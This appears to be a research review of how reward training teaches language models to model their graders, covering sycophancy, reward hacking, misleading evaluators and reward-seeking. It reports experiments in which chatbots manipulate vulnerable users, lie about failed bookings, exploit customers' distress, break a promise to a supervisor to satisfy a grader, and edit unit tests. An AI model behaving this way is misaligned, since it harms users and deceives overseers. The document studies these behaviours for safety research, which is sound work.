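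With the usual penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each answer with probability proportional to π_ref × exp(win rate/λ). *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favor better options but don't always choose the best one. The formula closely resembles the Boltzmann rule, but here it describes the trained system rather than people.

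### A language model as the judge

All the methods so far need people to compare answers, or a network that learned from people who did. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced some of those people with a language model and a list of about ten written principles. Anthropic's researchers wanted an assistant that was harmless without being evasive:

1. An assistant that had been through RLHF for helpfulness answers a harmful request. It then criticizes its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it.
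2. The researchers fine-tune a language model on the rewritten answers.
3. That model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to these picks, combined with human verdicts about helpfulness, and train the policy against it.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned about harm from human judgments. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the assistant had learned to evade. Taking people out of this step removed that bias. However, when crowdworkers evaluated the new assistant, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the comparison partly reflects that new instruction.

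This procedure keeps much of RLHF, including the reward model and human judgments of helpfulness. For harm, the reward model predicts a language model's judgments instead of people's. Ten short principles can't settle every case, so those judgments also depend on what the language model learned about harm from pretraining on human writing and from any later training. The language model is therefore also a model of humans, though a much less explicit one than the list of principles.

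*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the judge contributes. The researchers turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 criteria that a judge scores one by one, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Three language models each scored a set of answers on every one of these criteria and also ranked the answers according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted a weight to each criterion so that the weighted sum of scores reproduced the rankings.

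The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but when three models judged answers by it, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma, near zero for Alibaba's Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The weight might also reflect another quality that tends to accompany flattery and is missing from the rubric, but an auditor could at least see the weight and change it. When Gaebler and colleagues penalized sycophancy more heavily, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it. This also held for kinds of text the researchers had left out of training.

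A rubric can limit what a reward model learns, too. The researchers altered preference data so that it increasingly favored gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the policy, but rubric-based ones mostly did not, because the rubric had an item on whether an answer treated people differently by gender but none on which gender benefited. The researchers tested all this by selecting the best answers from a fixed set and fine-tuning on them, so it is unclear how well the weights would work if a policy could search for answers that exploit them.

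A rubric's text can also introduce its own bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric instructed the judge to favor avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

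For each of 20 values, the researchers trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model against a judge with that rubric, and another copy against a judge whose rubric favored the opposite value. They then measured how often the models went along with a user's claim when they should have challenged it:

| Rubric during training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
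| Emphasizes the opposite | 36.9% |

The first group agreed more than the last for all 20 values, with the largest difference, 6 points, for supportiveness. The average difference grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. About a third of the final difference came from the opposite rubrics lowering agreement below the neutral level. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often rubrics do so in practice.

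Human preferences may contribute less to sycophancy than people often assume. In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether raters prefer the more agreeable of two answers. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time. The difference was slightly smaller in votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and almost nil in Community Alignment. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points.

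Rubrics have become popular for tasks without a single correct answer, and some rubric methods work without human verdicts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that people preferred the trained model's creative writing to the untrained model's 70.5 percent of the time, although the method used no human preference data. The judge's standards for fiction, learned from human writing, were evidently close enough to readers' tastes. Other methods still use human preferences. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model that writes the rubrics earns a reward when its rubric favors the answer that people chose.

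Any of these judges can become a target, just as a reward model does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training optimizes the policy to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, whatever its designers intended. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), for example, among the rubric-based judges that compared answers in pairs, the one that best predicted preferences produced a policy that claimed to have followed instructions but scored lower on an instruction-following test than it had before training.

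### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes both the rater and the judge from the scoring. A program checks whether a math answer matches the known solution, whether code passes its unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output), or whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists three advantages of such programs: they give the same score every time, they cost almost nothing to run, and developers can work out what they are rewarding because the computation is known.

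When a unit test replaces the reward model or human rater, the score contains no prediction of a human verdict and no formula for how people choose. The test doesn't reward a confident tone or agreement with the user. This addresses much of Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about independent checks, since a program that passes its tests didn't pass by appealing to the people who will later inspect it.

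A learned grader doesn't have to model human verdicts either. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a language model to judge whether a coding agent's work is correct. For most of its training, the model gets +1 if its yes-or-no answer matches the result of the unit tests and −1 if it doesn't. Like a reward model, it is a network that predicts a verdict, but the verdict comes from a program.

People still wrote the tests, though, and the tests reflect their guesses about what could go wrong. If a programmer checks a sorting function on three lists, a function that has stored the three sorted lists will pass. Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but someone has to translate the theorem into formal language. If the translation leaves out a condition, a policy can earn full reward for proving the wrong statement. The tests and formal statements contain traces of how people specify tasks rather than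 how they judge answers, and an auditor can find these traces by reading them.

Models of humans are harder to remove from the policy itself, because it usually starts with what it learned about people from human writing. Verifiable rewards don't reinforce using that knowledge to please a reader, but they don't erase it. A policy can also learn to model an automated grader. The same policy may be trained on unit tests in one stage of post-training and on human preferences in another.

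*PaperGym* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train language models to reason. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that these rewards often focus on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Even there, it adds, developers may want to reward style, consistency or length. Those extra rewards depend on somebody's taste. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be verified. Developers still need a reward model, a rubric or a person to judge it.

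## How does a policy come to model the people who judge it?

Training makes a policy more likely to repeat whatever scored well, whichever grader supplies the scores. A score depends on the grader as well as on the answer. Blunt criticism of a poem may earn a thumbs-up from someone who wants to improve it and a thumbs-down from someone who hoped to hear that it was finished. Each update therefore adds a little information about the grader to the policy's weights, even though nobody set out to teach the policy about the grader.

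How much a policy can learn this way depends on the prompt. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a policy generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only learn what works on raters on average. When a chatbot's own users give the feedback, the prompt may contain the judge's opinions, mood and history. If flattery scores well only with users who sound insecure, training can make flattery more likely for those users alone.

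Training can reinforce only the answers a policy tries, and a pretrained language model already produces some flattery, salesmanship and reassurance.

An emergent model of judges can take three forms, which require increasingly strong evidence:

- **A habit that happens to please.** The policy writes long, confident answers for everyone. To find such a habit, researchers can compare the policy before and after training.
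- **Behavior that varies with cues about the judge.** The policy praises a poem more if the user wrote it. Researchers can test for this by changing the cue and leaving the poem alone.
- **An internal representation of the judge that guides behavior.** The policy represents what this person believes or will approve of, and uses that to choose its answer. Behavior alone can't establish this, because a collection of simple rules linking cues to responses could produce the same answers.

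The word "sycophancy" blurs these distinctions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word originally described calculated insincerity for personal gain. That meaning assumes a motive, which a habit of agreeing doesn't require.

### What is there before any human feedback

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from base models to released chatbots, on multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence endorsing one of the options. The sentence might attribute the answer to a professor, a stranger, or a user who admits to almost always getting these things wrong.

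Counting changed answers would mix up two things, how far the sentence moved the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separated them:

firmness = log( P(own answer) / P(suggested answer) ), without the suggestion

push = firmness − the same quantity with the suggestion

A suggestion that pushes a model by 1.5 switches it to the suggested answer if its firmness is 1, but not if its firmness is 2. A chatbot can therefore change its answers less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

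Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, and post-training did not change how the models ranked the sources. Post-training did make them more likely to drop an answer because the user objected. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held that answer. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than like weighing evidence.

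Deferring to professors and giving way to objections both vary with cues. Deference to professors reflects knowledge about people that models could later use during RLHF. They learned it without verdicts from judges, so it isn't an emergent model of judges. Giving way to objections is a better candidate for one, but optimization against verdicts can't fully explain it, because some of the post-trained models had only been trained to imitate example answers.

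Earlier evidence about finished chatbots is also mixed on the cause. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a text if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98 percent of questions. These tests change only what the user says and keep the content fixed, so they show that behavior varies with the user's cues.

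Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to see whether human judgments reward agreeing with the user. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

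Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, but some kinds increased during the actual reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

### When RLHF makes sycophancy worse

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which optimization increases agreement with a user's false belief. They start from the formula for the best policy that also underlies direct preference optimization, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For a given prompt,

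change in the probability of agreeing = Cov( A, exp(r/λ) ) / Z

The covariance and Z, the average of exp(r/λ), are computed over the starting policy's answers. Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/λ) than the others. When optimization is weak (large λ), this simplifies to agreeing answers having a higher average reward.

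Suppose the starting policy agrees 30 percent of the time and every correction scores 0. The table gives the share of agreeing answers after optimization for two reward patterns.

| Reward for agreeing | Weak optimization (λ = 10) | Strong optimization (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 32.1% | 53.8% |
| −1 nine times in ten, 5 one time in ten | 29.6% | 86.7% |

In the bottom row, agreeing answers score worse on average, so weak optimization makes them slightly less common. Strong optimization favors the rare agreeing answers that the reward model scores very highly. A developer who tested only a lightly trained policy would conclude that this reward model discourages sycophancy.

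The effect also depends on the starting policy, because optimization amplifies agreement that is already there. If the starting policy reliably corrected people and agreed only 1 percent of the time, a constant reward of 1 for agreeing would raise that to just 2.7 percent at λ = 1.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to the raters. Take every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when

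the average of log( P / (1 − P) ) > 0

This condition is stricter than requiring that raters usually prefer agreement. If 60 percent of raters favor the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent do in the remaining pair, the average log-odds of favoring agreement are about −0.09, because the near-unanimous rejection in one pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

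Raters might favor agreement with the user because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

To test the condition itself, they added a user's mistaken belief to each question, had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of N answers increased sycophancy as N grew, while on the rest it reduced sycophancy. This may help explain the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues, since the same reward model can increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others.

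In this analysis, a policy comes to follow a cue, the user's stated belief, if it sometimes agrees with the user and the reward favors those answers. The analysis does not require the policy to represent a judge internally.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Agreeing with users can also benefit an AI if people check some answers more than others. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company wants its AI to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. The user doesn't know whether it is, so she judges by the answer and, if she checks, by how far the answer was from the truth.

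Suppose a user expects a tax bill of $5,000, but the AI's evidence points to $6,000. A very reliable AI would trust its evidence and answer, say, $5,970. A less reliable one should give its evidence less weight, so its honest answer might be $5,300. An answer further from the user's expectation is therefore a sign of reliability, which gives the less reliable AI an incentive to exaggerate.

In this model, the best exaggeration multiplies the distance from the user's expectation by a constant. With the weights in the example (0.97 for the reliable AI and 0.3 for the other), the result depends on how often users check:

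| Share of answers checked | Multiplier | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | about $5,540 |
| A quarter | 1.19 | about $5,360 |
| All | 1.06 | about $5,320 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never removes it. If users accept unsurprising answers and are more likely to check surprising ones, the less reliable AI has a reason to give answers close to what the user expects. A check hurts it on average, even if it answers honestly, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. In one example with the same weights, the chance of a check rises from zero for a fully expected answer toward a quarter for a very surprising one. The best policy then moves about 85 percent of its answers toward the user's expectation and exaggerates the rest.

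The two theories imply different remedies. According to Shapira and colleagues, a reward that doesn't favor agreement won't amplify sycophancy. Cheng and Reshidi argue that removing rewards for agreement wouldn't remove the incentive to avoid scrutiny. Their theory also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic and disappears where the AI is almost as reliable as advertised.

The two causes could look the same in rating data, though. A rater who checks mainly surprising claims will miss more errors in agreeable answers, so the ratings will favor agreement even if the rater has no preference for it. Cheng and Reshidi also assume that the company chooses the reporting policy deliberately and that users know what it is, and they have no experiment showing that ordinary training produces the same policy. In their account, the company's calculations include the model of the human, and the AI only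 has to respond to what the user expects.

### Wrong answers that look right

A policy that knows nothing about an individual judge can still learn what judges tend to miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, giving human evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long story or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, evaluators' approval of the policy's work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while its correctness barely changed. When the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers about stories that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 percent before RLHF to 70.2 percent afterward.

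For the programming task, the researchers built a model of the evaluators into the reward. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests available. The policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. These programs were also less readable and had fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

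The story results are weaker than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code, and their paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the reward model's input left out the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. The policy's input included the story, but cut so heavily that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could teach the policy little except persuasion.

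Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again with this new setup, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original fall depended on more than the missing text.

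They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut off. The evaluators were misled more often, but a competent RLHF pipeline probably wouldn't have produced the answers that misled them. At most, the study shows that the policy learned a habit that works on evaluators in general, because the policy had no cues about which evaluator it would face.

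### Learning whom to manipulate

Feedback from users provides those cues. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated user feedback to see what would happen. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The chatbot replies to simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written tens of thousands of opening situations, so that training would not depend on a few memorized cases.
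2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10. In most settings, this was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these labels with KTO, the prospect-theory method, and the updated chatbot starts again at step 1.

There were four settings:

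| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encouraging the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip or table | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claiming success, or talking the user out of booking |
| Advice about trying something risky | The good experience they had after trying it | Leaving out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
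| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Strong agreement, however extreme the view |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original chatbot almost never behaved this way outside the risky-advice setting. The behavior also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The therapy experiment had most users reward sound advice, because it would be unrealistic for all of them to reward encouragement of a harmful urge. Each conversation included a note about the user's background and character. The notes described users who rewarded encouragement as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in those users and behave properly with the rest.

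In further experiments, half the users were exploitable and the researchers changed what gave them away:

- **Favorite color.** Exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.
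- **No note, with only subtle hints in the user's message.** The chatbot struggled to tell users apart from one message but had no trouble when the conversation had two turns.
- **Identical opening messages.** The chatbot had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it faced. It behaved harmfully with 75 percent of exploitable users and 20 percent of the others.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that optimizing for feedback creates behavior that varies with cues about the judge. Nothing in human writing suggests that people who like red want encouragement to gamble, so the chatbot must have learned that link from the ratings. The color result also shows that the behavior doesn't require any representation of what the user wants, since a simple association between "red" and encouragement would be enough.

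When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often showed that it was willing to manipulate users for their own good. This may not be evidence of an internal model of the user, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusions from it.

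One of the two main methods tried for preventing the harm was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this had little effect on the harmful behavior even when safety data made up 75 percent of the total. It did improve the chatbots' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so they looked safer than they were. Those tests often showed no change after the harmful training anyway, and they showed no difference when only 2 percent of users were exploitable.

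The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the discarded conversations as bad examples. Screening often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini had trouble recognizing. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

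Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and they acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They also wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward harmful replies. The study therefore shows what training on exploitable feedback does, but it doesn't measure how many people give such feedback. The same language model usually served as both the starting chatbot and the simulated user, so the chatbot may have found replies that this simulator rated highly but a person would not.

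An episode from 2025 suggests that user feedback can have similar, if milder, effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because it was sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi report that OpenAI partly blamed giving too much weight to short-term user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a company's explanation of its own product, without a controlled comparison. It supports the idea that feedback can teach a model to please users, but not that the model singled out vulnerable users.

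Newer models can single out vulnerable users without feedback training for that purpose. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's customer assistant. In one example, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When given hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

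Of the 15 models, 14 promoted the company's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or financial strain to do so. The study compared each disclosure with a matched message stating the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. In nine open models, the goal increased exploitation of the disclosed situation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who were not, and the difference for distress was 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to had no such effect, and the models exploited a customer's lack of knowledge less than its opposite. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies.

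The behavior again varies with cues about a person, but here the person is a customer rather than the judge, and the goal comes from an instruction instead of a reward. The result matters for the emergence of judge models mainly because most of these models can already use a customer's distress to push a product they are told to sell, so training on feedback would only have to reward that behavior.

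### Reporting what is true or predicting what a person would say

None of these experiments shows that an internal representation of the judge guides a policy's answers. The best-known argument that training could produce one is theoretical. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans look good only because a thief has tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering.

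The obvious remedy is to add a component, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. At least two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- **The direct translator** looks up what the prediction system represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and answers that.

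As long as people are right about every training case, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and nobody can supply reliable answers for those cases. We therefore can't distinguish the two by adding more data of the same kind.

Human mistakes make this problem worse. If people mislabel 2 percent of the training cases in a predictable way, a perfect human simulator matches every label, while a perfect direct translator matches only 98 percent. Training then actively favors the simulator, which predicts what people would say, over the translator, which reports what the system represents. Training also pushes a reward model to copy raters' mistakes, but with a reporter the result would be a system that has the truth available and answers with what people believe instead.

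The human simulator ignores most of what the prediction system represents, so one proposed remedy is for developers to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without being more honest. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers would change with the state.

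The argument proves that good answers in training don't guarantee honest reporting, but not that training will find the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible at first sight that translating directly is the more natural solution. They look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if it could plausibly fail. Developers can also deliberately train a policy to exploit its grader. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit reward models' biases and conceal that it does so. The model is useful for testing detection methods, but because the researchers trained it to behave this way, it isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF produces the same behavior.

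Similar answers can come from different internal processes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that saw only the text identified the mode 57.8 percent of the time, while the model's internal activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. This separation alone doesn't show that the activations represent the user's beliefs or that the model uses them to choose its answer.

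## How can one tell whether a policy relies on a model of its grader?

A policy that aims to satisfy its grader and a policy that aims at what its developers want behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Suppose developers train a coding assistant against a good set of unit tests. An assistant that tries to write working code will pass, and so will one that only tries to pass the tests. More training can't separate the two, because both already earn full reward. The same difficulty arises in distinguishing Christiano, Cotra and Xu's direct translator from their human simulator.

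*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish policies that rely on a model of their grader from those that don't. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, where a belief is information that the model acts on as if it were true. A policy that writes long answers only because they once scored well doesn't qualify, since it would keep writing them after learning that the grader now prefers short ones. The definition applies to one kind of task at a time, because the same model might attend to users' satisfaction in conversation and to unit tests when programming.

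The easiest test is to read the model's written reasoning, which sometimes mentions a grader. But the reasoning can leave out what produced an answer. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, discussed graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in some transcripts the model aimed its final action at the grader without discussing graders in its reasoning.

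Another simple test is to state in the prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another. A capable model may not believe this or may recognize it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 such a prompt, it treated the contrast as a test and submitted code in the user's preferred style. Both a model loyal to the user and a model trying to impress an evaluator would do this.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

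The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training instead of by prompting:

1. They pick a choice with no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a comprehension, which is a single compact expression, or with a step-by-step loop.
2. A language model writes two sets of about 4,600 documents each, in the form of news articles, internal memos, academic papers and so on. One set describes an OpenAI grader that rewards comprehensions, and the other describes users who prefer loops.
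3. They finetune a copy of the model on both sets.
4. They finetune a second copy on documents in which the grader and the users have swapped preferences.
5. Both copies get the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

If R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions, then

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

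The model follows the grader if the gap is positive and the users if it is negative. To average over several choices, the researchers use log(R / (1 − R)) instead of R, because a rate already near 0 or 100 percent can move only slightly closer to that limit.

The documents describe only what the grader and the users want. If they also described AI systems that wrote comprehensions, the model could simply imitate those systems.

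The documents need two parties with opposite preferences because a model may apply what it learns about one party to others. A model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favored comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and began to use comprehensions.

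To check the method on models with known aims, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, which was the least successful of the three, and note that the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader. This explanation is plausible, but a model trained to please users can still look mildly reward-seeking, so the change in a gap over training is better evidence than its size at one moment.

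### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of o3 that OpenAI saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law used as a control. Gaps between pairs of these rivals changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favor was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the evidence was mixed on the other two.

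Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
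| Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the preferences multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 68, and the early checkpoint's by about 2. The late checkpoint did what the grader preferred in both rows, even when the developers, not the grader, wanted the task finished. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would have thought the model was honest.

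Before it learned from any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate, so it behaved much as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general, which is a reason to compare the two rows rather than read much into either one alone.

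In one transcript, the late checkpoint wrote that OpenAI's leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote that the grader runs unit tests, that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and that it should therefore make the promise and edit the file anyway. The researchers chose this transcript because it is explicit. The comparison between the two copies is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what a model writes about its reasons. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

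The researchers found that neither better absorption of the documents by later checkpoints nor better recall from longer reasoning accounts for the growth. Better absorption would probably also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and EU law. But they studied one training run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. They also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

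Models that had learned to cheat gave the method a further test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with public weights, on coding tasks until both learned to edit the unit tests instead of solving the problems. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was:

| Model | Before this training | After |
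|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat that way had made the models more responsive to unrelated information about a grader's preferences. The size of Kimi K2.5's gaps is harder to interpret, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and Kimi K2.5 isn't an OpenAI model.

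These experiments show that a model will use information about a grader when researchers supply it. To find out whether a model tracks its grader during ordinary training, researchers have to look at the model's internal activity.

### Turning activations into text

As a language model processes a text, it represents each token internally as lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate between activations and ordinary text. The first copy turns an activation h into a short description z. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces

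loss = ‖ h − reconstruction(z) ‖²

so a description scores well if it preserves the information needed to rebuild the activation. The finished translators, built for three Claude models, captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across several neighboring tokens more often than isolated ones. Both comparisons rely on checking claims against the text, and nobody can check a description of what a model believes that way.

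Researchers can, however, change the activation and see whether behavior changes. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers, and then a user asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the formula. The reward did appear in the descriptions of the model's activations. The researchers edited these descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector.

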